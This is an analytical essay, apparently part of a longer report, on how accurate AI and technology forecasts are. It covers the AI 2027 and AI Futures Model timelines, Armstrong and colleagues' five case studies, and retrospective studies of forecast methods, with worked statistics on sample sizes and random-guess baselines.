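The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the podcast episode AXRP *50* (2026), Daniel Filan interviews co-author Eli Lifland and describes AI 2027 as a story with a fork near the end, plus appendices of numerical forecasts. One appendix predicts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the programming work of the company's best engineers, but faster and more cheaply.

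The forecasters used two methods. In one, they extrapolated METR's task time horizon to a length they thought sufficient. In the other, they estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tasks, listed the ways real work is harder than those tasks, and guessed how long each gap would take to close. They shortened both estimates to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

Critics mainly attacked the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together with it take

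T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10T months, or less than four years if T is 4.5. The blogger titotal objected in June 2025 that the starting point hardly matters on such a curve. An AI limited to one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do an hour's work. He also found that the curve fitted past data badly. The defence is that growth has to speed up eventually, which Kwa also finds plausible. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has started or that 10% is the right figure.

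Lifland, who helped build the model, didn't fully trust the result either. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he gave 2030 as his own, to allow for mistakes he hadn't thought of. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to replace human researchers altogether, a harder milestone, in 2027. If that is right, the model's date was better than his, though still too late. Which forecast looked better had changed within three months, before either date arrived.

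### The AI Futures Model

The same group released a successor, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. In its simulation, AI first automates coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing promising experiments), and then improves itself with little human help. The main quantity is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The model includes growth in computing power and human research staff. Unlike Cotra's 2020 model, it also lets AI speed up the research that produces better AI.

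The first milestone is an automated coder, which has arrived when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters again chose a task time horizon to decide how much effective compute this takes. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They had shortened their estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, mainly because of new measurements.

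Kokotajlo had also cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change to the model's input was based on expert intuition. If the horizon grows exponentially and doubles every four months, a threefold cut brings the date forward by about six months (4 × log₂ 3).

By August the group had decided to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which greatly affects the predicted date. The group added two other ways of setting the threshold. One is based on AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds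 up a company's programmers.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table uses his threshold and doubling time and varies only the present uplift.

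| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, probably an underestimate | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.7 | A researcher's private estimate for AI research labour | 4.8 | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff, April 2026 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The threshold now matters much less. The full model implies an uplift of about 32 at the milestone, and using that instead of 20 adds only three or four months to the forecast. But the dates in the table span more than two and a half years because people disagree about how much AI helps programmers today. That disagreement is easier to resolve than one about the threshold, since researchers can measure present uplift with experiments but can't measure how capable an automated coder has to be until one exists.

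Each forecaster also chose how much weight to give the three methods. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift method's results before he set his own inputs for it. Brendan Halstead thought the finished model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

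### A surprise in November

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group.

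All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will have an AI that can replace its human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median was February 2027. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

A model isn't refuted when something happens that it gave a 4% chance. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the published report leaves out much of the evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic changed its training method late, the change explains some of it too. Tadepalli adds that faster AI research is little evidence that AI will soon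 go from automating that research to outperforming experts in every field, which may need data that only other fields can supply.

Other evidence suggests that the group's forecasts are too aggressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 times those in OpenAI's data and 114 times those in Google's. Real research tasks are messier than test problems, so some gap is to be expected, but Naam also found that the gap was growing.

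### Finding the faulty input

The best argument for explicit models is that people can find the mistakes in them. When I. J. Good moved his predicted date by sixteen years, nobody could tell which belief had changed. A reader of Cotra's report can see that she was roughly right about computing and wrong about algorithms, then change one number and rerun the calculation. In August the AI Futures group noticed that its simulation let a company benefit from new algorithms without taking time to train a new model on them. Correcting this made the fastest simulated take-offs less likely.

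Models also let people check one estimate against another. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be arriving two to three times as fast. She then assumed that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

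rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing).

With computing fixed, a speed-up of two to three times requires labour to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised this to about ten. Anthropic's staff reported about twelve. The match is encouraging, but a different assumption would also fit. If labour counted for only a third of the total, it would have to rise by the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, and that range also includes twelve.

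Errors are harder to trace in models with more parts. Cotra's model has so few parts that one stands out as the likely source of an error. After the surprise in November, Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the inputs and the structure of their larger model, but could not reach firm conclusions about what caused the surprise. They still changed their forecasts, mainly because of METR's report.

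### A forecast written as a story

Kokotajlo also wrote one of the best-known forecasts made without a formal model. "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021) is a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it by asking what was most likely to happen next, writing that down and asking again. His own organisation, the AI Futures Project, says on its *About Us* page that the story "held up well". He expected chatbots to become popular and AI assistants to be in wide use by 2026, and both happened. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero reached roughly that level in 2022. He also gave AI propaganda a large role, and so far it has been less effective than he feared.

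Kokotajlo's story gave readers a better picture of 2026 than Cotra's model did, but Cotra was estimating when AI would transform the world and didn't try to describe the years before that. The story is also famous partly because it predicted well. Many people have written stories about the future of AI, and hardly anyone goes back to score the ones that failed.

A scenario written by choosing the likeliest next step at each point tends to move too fast. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each most likely takes a month but occasionally takes six. The scenario would have the project finish in ten months, though it will usually take longer. AI 2027 has the same tendency, and its authors have said that the scenario ran faster than their median forecasts.

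In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in. The figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In these assessments, they judged the speed-up of AI research to be far behind the scenario, partly because they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025. After METR's November report, they put it five months ahead of the scenario.

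Kokotajlo now also uses the scenario as a forecasting method. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder arrives in mid 2027. In August he moved his model's date one month earlier to account for this.

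## What can a comparison of five famous predictions show?

Kokotajlo's story and Cotra's model are hard to rank because they predict different things. The same problem affects the lessons about method that Armstrong and colleagues drew from five case studies in 2014. The table gives their labels and verdicts, and the last column updates each verdict to late 2026.

| Case | Type | Methods | Credibility when made | Verdict in 2014 | Late 2026 |
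|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Plan | Expert judgement, outside view | High | Very wrong | Decades late, but machines now do most of what it described |
| Dreyfus on alchemy, 1965 | Metastatement | Outside view, non-expert judgement, philosophical argument | Low | Mostly right, but taken too far | Right about the next few years, wrong about the limits of digital computers |
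| Searle's Chinese room, 1980 | Metastatement, scenario | Philosophical argument, expert judgement | Philosophers disagreed | Two extracted predictions right, one too early to judge | The third looks doubtful |
| Kurzweil's book, 1999 | Timelines, scenarios | Expert judgement, causal model, non-causal model, philosophical argument | Good on computing, poor on evolution | 42% right for 2009, which is impressive | About 24% right for 2019 |
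| Omohundro's drives, 2008 | Metastatement | Philosophical argument, expert judgement | Expert in machine learning, not philosophy | Weak claim nearly certain, strong claim unproven | Some evidence for the weak claim, strong claim still open |

Armstrong and colleagues discuss how believable a prediction would have looked at the time for only two of the five, Dartmouth and Dreyfus. The other three entries in that column come from their remarks about each author's expertise and arguments. Their list of methods also omits the outside view for Kurzweil and Omohundro, although they write that Kurzweil's predictions mostly group several exponential trends together and notice that Omohundro expects all utility-maximising agents to behave alike.

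They conclude that all the predictors were overconfident and that models did better than expert intuition alone. They also found that a prediction's initial credibility is a poor guide to its accuracy, because the Dartmouth prediction looked much stronger than Dreyfus's but turned out much worse.

### Overconfidence without probabilities

Overconfidence is easiest to measure when forecasters state probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues report none from the five texts, so they had to judge overconfidence from the wording and the outcome.

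Dreyfus fits their conclusion well, since he turned a boundary that "may be near" into a flat denial. Omohundro also fits, because he claimed that his drives would appear in AI "of any design" without defending the assumptions this requires. Kurzweil's overconfidence shows mainly in how he graded his own predictions. Besides the count of 102 correct out of 108, he gave another of 127 out of 147, or 86%, while the volunteers' figure was 42%. It is harder to say what Searle was overconfident about as a forecaster, because Armstrong and colleagues had to extract his predictions for him.

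They are inconsistent about Dartmouth, writing that the full proposal doesn't give an impression of overconfidence and then criticising its overconfidence a page later. Both readings have some support. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) admitted that their idea about language had "never been very precisely formulated" and called their conjecture about creativity "clearly incomplete". But Hertog reports in Dartmouth's alumni magazine that McCarthy also hoped to have a model of a thinking machine "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer" by the summer of 1956.

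This lesson is hard to generalise because Armstrong and colleagues picked some of the most famous predictions about AI. People tend to remember bold predictions and forget cautious ones, so five famous predictions would probably look overconfident even if most predictors were careful.

### Only one case contains a model

Armstrong and colleagues write that predictions from models were better than those "founded solely on expert intuition". None of their five cases relies on expert intuition alone. Even Dartmouth, which comes closest, also uses the outside view. All five depend partly on somebody's judgement, and only Kurzweil's includes a model, so the comparison is between one book and four texts that also differ from it in subject, period and type. The scores aren't comparable either, because volunteers marked Kurzweil's book statement by statement, while the other four got a general verdict.

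The better argument comes from the Kurzweil case. His predictions did fairly well but his assessment of them was poor, so Armstrong and colleagues advise readers to trust his model more than his judgement. But assessing his own old predictions was a different task from making new ones, and he had a reputation to protect. The predictions also required judgement about what people would buy, so the 42% result reflects both the model and his judgement. In addition, the part that did well was the extrapolation of computing trends, while Armstrong and colleagues dismissed his causal model, the Law of Accelerating Returns.

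A different choice of expert might have reversed the comparison. Claude Shannon signed the Dartmouth proposal, but Muehlhauser found him much more cautious a few years later. In 1963 Shannon expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to search for solutions. He expected little that was spectacular from simulated neurons over the same period, and thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser considers these expectations reasonable even in hindsight. They were also expert judgement, so using them as the case study instead of the proposal would have given that method a success.

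### How credible was Dartmouth?

The lesson about credibility depends on a single pair of cases, a respected plan that failed and an outsider's attack that succeeded. If credible and incredible predictions each came true half the time, and someone picked one of each at random, the credible one would fail and the other succeed in a quarter of such pairs. Armstrong and colleagues didn't pick at random, and they may have been drawn to this pair because it makes a memorable story.

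People at the time were also less impressed by Dartmouth than the table suggests. The organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. Robert Morison of the foundation offered $7,500, explaining that the subject was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and that he preferred "a modest gamble" (Petrovic 2026, *How did the 1955 plan for AI go?*). Funders cut budgets for many reasons, but Morison doesn't seem to have expected a breakthrough by September.

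At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce to share their optimism. Pierce ran research at Bell Labs and admitted that he was no expert on computers. Minsky thought an IBM 704, a 1950s machine, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and asked whether he would live long enough to see Minsky's bets settled.

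Muehlhauser tried to work out which side he would have taken. He thinks he might well have believed optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. If he had spent more than 40 hours seriously estimating the pace of progress, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

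Muehlhauser isn't confident about this, because nobody can now read Dreyfus's report without knowing how the next fifty years went. In 1965 he might have assumed that the experts had seen a flaw he couldn't, or he might never have read a philosopher's attack on famous scientists. He would also have had less reason to doubt the experts, because most of the research showing how badly experts do at long-range forecasting had not yet been published.

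If his guess is right, the credibility of these predictions depended a good deal on how much effort the reader put in. Armstrong and colleagues judged credibility largely by the authors' credentials and by how plausible the arguments looked. That may be a poor guide for readers in a hurry, though it improves if they spend a week checking the claims.

### What remains of the Dartmouth verdict

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could write that nobody had completed any of the Dartmouth tasks. The proposal's opening paragraph names four things machines should learn to do, and twelve years later the position is very different:

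- Use language. Machines now do this fluently. They don't do it in the way McCarthy planned, which was to invent an artificial language with its own rules of conjecture.
- Form abstractions and concepts. Systems trained on text and code do this well enough to carry what they learn from one subject to another. Systems that learn from pictures of physical scenes are weaker. Petrovic cites a test in which their success at moving an object fell from about 50% to 12% when the colour of the agent changed, and to 6% when the background changed.
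- Solve problems "now reserved for humans". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an obvious example, even though a mathematician guided the work. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself.
- Improve themselves. This is only partly done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May. Given a program that trains a small model, Claude made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But people still chose the goals, and no system could design its own successor without them.

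So the statement that nobody has completed any of the tasks is no longer true, although "complete" is a vague standard for something like forming concepts. The proposal's prediction of a significant advance in one summer still failed, and McCarthy later noted that the workshop never produced a report.

One of the proposal's more specific claims has also held up poorly. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs for the computers they had, "not lack of machine capacity". Better methods have mattered a great deal, but today's conversational systems also needed far more computing power than any machine of 1955 could supply. The proposal's central conjecture suggests first describing intelligence precisely and then programming it, but these systems are neural networks, which were on the proposal's list of topics, and they learned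 from examples instead.

A prediction can therefore be wrong about the date and right about the substance, and a single verdict hides this. Dreyfus has nearly the opposite record. He was a better guide than the Dartmouth proposal for a funder deciding in 1965 what to expect by 1975, but the proposal was the better guide to whether digital computers could ever use language. In 2014 Dreyfus looked like the better predictor on both questions, but by 2026 the proposal had proved better on the second.

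Until somebody achieves something, the claim that it is impossible looks right, and the claim that it is possible looks wrong or at least unproven. Early verdicts therefore favour sceptics. An achievement permanently refutes the claim of impossibility, so later verdicts can only move towards the optimists. If philosophers mostly argue that things are impossible and engineers mostly argue that they are possible, the year chosen for the comparison affects which method seems to work.

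Even when a prediction specifies a date, scorers have some room for judgment. The volunteers who scored Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, a generous allowance for a ten-year forecast. With the same allowance, his predictions that most meetings and teaching would be remote by 2019 would also count as true, since both came true in 2020.

### How many predictions would a fair test need?

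Suppose one method produces correct predictions 40% of the time and another 60%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference between two methods that are equally good, which is the significance level. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real, which is the test's power. If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of scored predictions needed for each method is about

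n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 40% and 60%, the square bracket is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, and the squared difference is 0.04. This gives 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95 predictions per method.

A bigger difference takes fewer predictions to detect. The test would need only 21 predictions per method if the rates were 30% and 70%, but about 390 per method if they were 45% and 55%. Testing all six methods in the 2012 scheme at 95 each would take 570 scored predictions, and somewhat more to allow for the number of comparisons. Armstrong and Sotala's database had 257 predictions, and only 15 of those that gave a date for human-level AI had come due.

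The formula also assumes that the predictions are independent, and Kurzweil's 172 statements aren't. If n results have an average correlation of r with each other, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 172 statements are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. Adding more statements from the same book would hardly help, because at that correlation the equivalent number can never exceed ten.

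The database has a milder version of this problem. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' revised version and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A search by people with different contacts might have found quite different predictions.

Even a large sample would need to be chosen and scored fairly. Researchers would have to draw predictions from a complete list, including forgotten ones, and compare methods on similar questions from the same period. They would also have to set the scoring date and the standard for success in advance. The people who label the methods would have to be different from those who judge the results, and preferably neither group would know who made each prediction.

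In the 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues chose the cases, assigned the methods and gave every verdict except Kurzweil's score. MIRI's *New Paper* notes that Sotala, one of those colleagues, contributed while he was a researcher at MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued for a thesis very similar to Omohundro's. The favourable verdict on Omohundro may still be right, but someone with no connection to the debate should check it.

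The Kurzweil study comes closest to a fair test. Nine volunteers judged his statements in random order, each covering between 10 and all 172 of them. But they didn't judge another forecaster's predictions for 2009 by the same rules, so there is no comparable score for his 42%.

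## Does method predict accuracy in large collections of technology forecasts?

A fair comparison of two methods needs roughly a hundred scored predictions for each. There aren't yet enough about AI, but there are enough about technology as a whole. Governments, companies and think tanks have published forecasts with target dates since the 1960s, on subjects ranging from crops to rockets, and many of those dates have passed.

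### Over a thousand forecasts, sorted by method

The US Department of Defense wanted a record of past accuracy against which to judge new forecasting tools, and the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of BryceTech, compiled one. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported on a first batch of about 300 forecasts. Carie Mullins, a co-author, extended the work in a 2012 report. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the team was able to check 1,055 against later evidence.

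The researchers recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, its forecast range, the field of technology and the kind of publication. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast range before or after the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 had a range of ten years, so it was successful if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003.

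Fye and colleagues found that only two of the nine attributes, method and forecast range, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the success rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

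In the larger 2012 collection, forecasts based on numeric trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods did significantly better than a random guess. But Mullins couldn't build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes. Method made a difference on average but left most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

### Right about whether, wrong about when

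Fye and colleagues also found that expert sourcing (asking specialists) produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. They concluded that expert sourcing is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

Both findings can be true because the researchers scored dates and occurrence separately. Take Simon's and Kurzweil's forecasts of a computer chess champion. Under the 30% rule, Simon's ten-year forecast of 1957 needed the event to happen between 1964 and 1970. It happened in 1997, so he was wrong about the date and right about the occurrence. Kurzweil, with his date of 1998, was right about both. (He also had thirty more years of chess programs to look at.)

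Which method scores better across a whole collection can also depend on whether we count every forecast that eventually comes true or only those that come true on time. Suppose 80 of 100 expert forecasts eventually come true, 25 of them on time, while 60 of 100 trend forecasts come true, 45 of them on time.

Such a split may arise because specialists know what is feasible and what laboratories are working on, but the date also depends on money, manufacturing and customers. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post, gives a similar impression of past futurists, who were much better at judging what was technically possible than at saying when it would arrive.

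The occurrence score is easy to do well on, though. It has no deadline, so a forecast that hasn't come true may still do so later. Forecasters also get credit for predicting events that were almost bound to happen at some point.

### The long-range follow-up

Open Philanthropy, which had also asked for Cotra's report, hired Mullins to repeat the exercise on forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) used 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, covering economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. She extracted 761 usable forecasts and could check 435. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and its last two columns also exclude 12 forecasts with extreme errors.

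| Method | Forecasts checked | Right about the date | Event had happened | Average error if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Quantitative trends were again the most accurate method for predicting dates. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a lead over expert sourcing, but their lead over models could easily be chance. Expert sourcing also came last at predicting whether events would occur, so the 2013 pattern, in which different methods did best on dates and on occurrence, didn't recur.

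Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single report, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1964, so the bottom row of the table mostly reflects the accuracy of that report. If forecasts from the same report have an average correlation of only 0.1, those 60 provide about as much information as nine independent ones. All the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA document.

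The quantitative trends came from three documents, whose success rates were 20%, 43% and 68%. That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table. Without the most accurate document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, quantitative trends were right 37% of the time, about the same as models. Quantitative trends may have done well because extrapolation works or because NASA's forecasters in the 1970s were skilled.

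### How good is a random guess?

A success rate of 48% means little without something to compare it with. Mullins imagined a guesser who picks a date between one and 36 years ahead, for an event that is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. With 30% allowed on either side, a forecast t years ahead has a window of 1 + 0.6t years. The average t is 18.5, so the guesser succeeds about

(1 + 0.6 × 18.5) ÷ 59 ≈ 21%

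of the time. This assumes that the event does happen at some point in those 59 years, which nobody could have promised for most of the items on the list.

Mullins concluded that every method did better than guessing, but expert sourcing did worse, at 17%, once she excluded the outliers. Her test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing. Expert sourcing wasn't clearly worse, but that doesn't show it was better.

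The 30% rule also complicates her finding about forecast range. Success rates were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that, so she reported that no range was more accurate than another. But the rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of seven years and a thirty-year forecast a window of 19. By her method, a random guess would be right 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The similar success rates therefore suggest that longer forecasts did worse relative to guessing, which agrees with the 2013 result.

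### Three studies that don't compare methods

The other well-known studies of long-range accuracy don't compare methods at all.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. It rated about 80% of those in computers and communication as right, compared with about 50% or less in every other field. All 100 forecasts came from one book, so the results compare subjects rather than forecasting methods.

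Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) revisited 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981. The forecasters had expected nine to happen and nine not to. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right after thirty years. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated the statements' accuracy from 0 to 1, making 637 assessments in total. Overall accuracy was high, at 76% according to Karnofsky. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical effects.

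The scoring was quite generous. If an author wrote that a technology might be available given enough progress in some line of research, Kott and Perconti shortened this to "would be available". They counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had demonstrated a working system, even if no army used it. A system that appeared ten years early could have counted as a failure under the stricter rule about dates.

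Forecasts about computers did unusually well in all these studies except the one on mental health, which had none, and the 2018 follow-up, which didn't report them separately. Fye and colleagues found the same for computers and robots, but couldn't explain it from their data. Albright credits sustained trends in the underlying technology. If he is right, the effects of subject and method on accuracy are hard to separate, because forecasters had the best trends to extend in computing.

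### Why Muehlhauser learned so little

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 follow-up and was disappointed by it. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, he advised against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up and explained why old forecasts in general are hard to learn from.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Another was for "reliable weather forecasts" by some time between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for reliability. Both come from the RAND report that supplied nearly all the expert forecasts, so the report's low score may partly reflect loose wording. To score vague terms consistently, Mullins used a dictionary that defines "several" as four to ten and "significant" as more than 15%, but the forecasters may have meant something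 else.

Forecasters also rarely gave a confidence level. Under Mullins's rules, "will", "should" and "probably" all count as predictions that the event will happen. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten forecasts and gives each a 60% chance of coming true, four will fail on average, and these rules count them as mistakes.

Muehlhauser also criticizes the follow-up's treatment of every forecast as a claim that something will first happen in about a certain year. One of the 1964 forecasts predicted that the military would use a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Taken literally, this was 42 years off, because the bazooka dates from 1942, but the forecasters presumably knew about bazookas and meant something better.

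The rule can also be too lenient. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. Because the forecast was made 28 years ahead, the rule would count it as a success if the concentration reached 380 at any time from 1992 to 2008.

He also points out that there is usually no baseline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave his forecasters fixed sets of answers, so he knew how often a random choice would be right. Researchers can seldom work this out for old reports, and Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-guess baselines in the 2013 and 2018 studies convincing. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts.

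### Easy quantities and hard events

The most serious problem in comparing methods is that some forecasts are much easier than others, and people don't choose their methods at random. Extending a trend requires a series of past measurements, so forecasters tend to use this method for things that people measure regularly and that change smoothly, such as population or fuel efficiency. There is no such series for a cure for cancer, so forecasters ask a panel of experts.

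Suppose trend extrapolation and expert intuition are each right 70% of the time about smooth quantities and 20% of the time about one-off events. If 60% of the trend forecasts concern smooth quantities, their overall success rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If only 10% of the expert forecasts concern smooth quantities, their overall success rate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%. Extrapolation then looks twice as good, even though the two methods are equally accurate on each type of question.

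Differences in subject explain part of the accuracy gap between methods in the 2018 data. Forecasts about the economy were right only 18% of the time, compared with 39% for everything else. Mullins notes that about half of the economic forecasts used scenarios and only a tenth used quantitative methods. If accuracy depended only on whether a forecast was about the economy, quantitative trends would still have beaten scenarios by about 5 percentage points. The actual gap was 17 points, so the economic forecasts explain less than a third of it. Differences in difficulty within each subject could explain more, but nobody has measured them.

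This problem is worse because, in both collections, more than 40% of the usable forecasts could not be verified. Those that could be verified probably over-represent things that statistical agencies count, which favours extrapolators.

Giving every method the same questions would solve the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 tournament by applying simple rules to the questions that experts and superforecasters had answered. It is too late to do this for the forecasts in old documents.

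### Luu's futurists

Two more reviews score famous individuals, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu searched Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists for people whose predictions were old enough to check, to learn which habits of reasoning had worked. He gave percentage scores only to people with enough precise predictions that were already due. All the futurists from the list did badly, so he added some people he remembered as having done well.

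| Forecaster | Accuracy | What the predictions relied on, according to Luu |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Exponential progress in computers and biotechnology, which would solve almost anything |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 7% | Accelerating growth, with the facts rounded up to fit |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | 10% | Existing trends, with much less rounding up |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 50% | Deep knowledge of the field, and information reaching Amazon and Google |
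| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Very conservative bets against other people's bad predictions |

Luu gave several other forecasters no accuracy percentage. Alvin Toffler's predictions were mostly too vague to score, though Luu says he tended to call a trend important just before it stopped. Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft gave no clear dates, but Luu finds their picture of the future uncannily accurate.

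Luu's bad forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew each subject only superficially, and didn't study their mistakes. The good ones knew their subject in depth and learned from their errors.

His best example is life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and growth was slowing if anything. Luu adds that engineers already expected the unusually fast shrinking of transistors to be temporary, and that Kurzweil would have learned this by asking them.

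This seems to contradict Mullins, since Luu's worst forecasters extended trends and his best relied on expertise. But the label "trend extrapolation" covers two quite different practices: a government statistician extending a measured series, and Kurzweil picking a growth rate and assuming it will accelerate. The label doesn't show how carefully a forecaster handled the data.

Luu's own comparison is also weak, because he chose forecasters he remembered as successful and then looked for what they had in common. Caplan's perfect score mainly shows that easy predictions come true, which is again Muehlhauser's point about difficulty.

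### Karnofsky's science fiction writers

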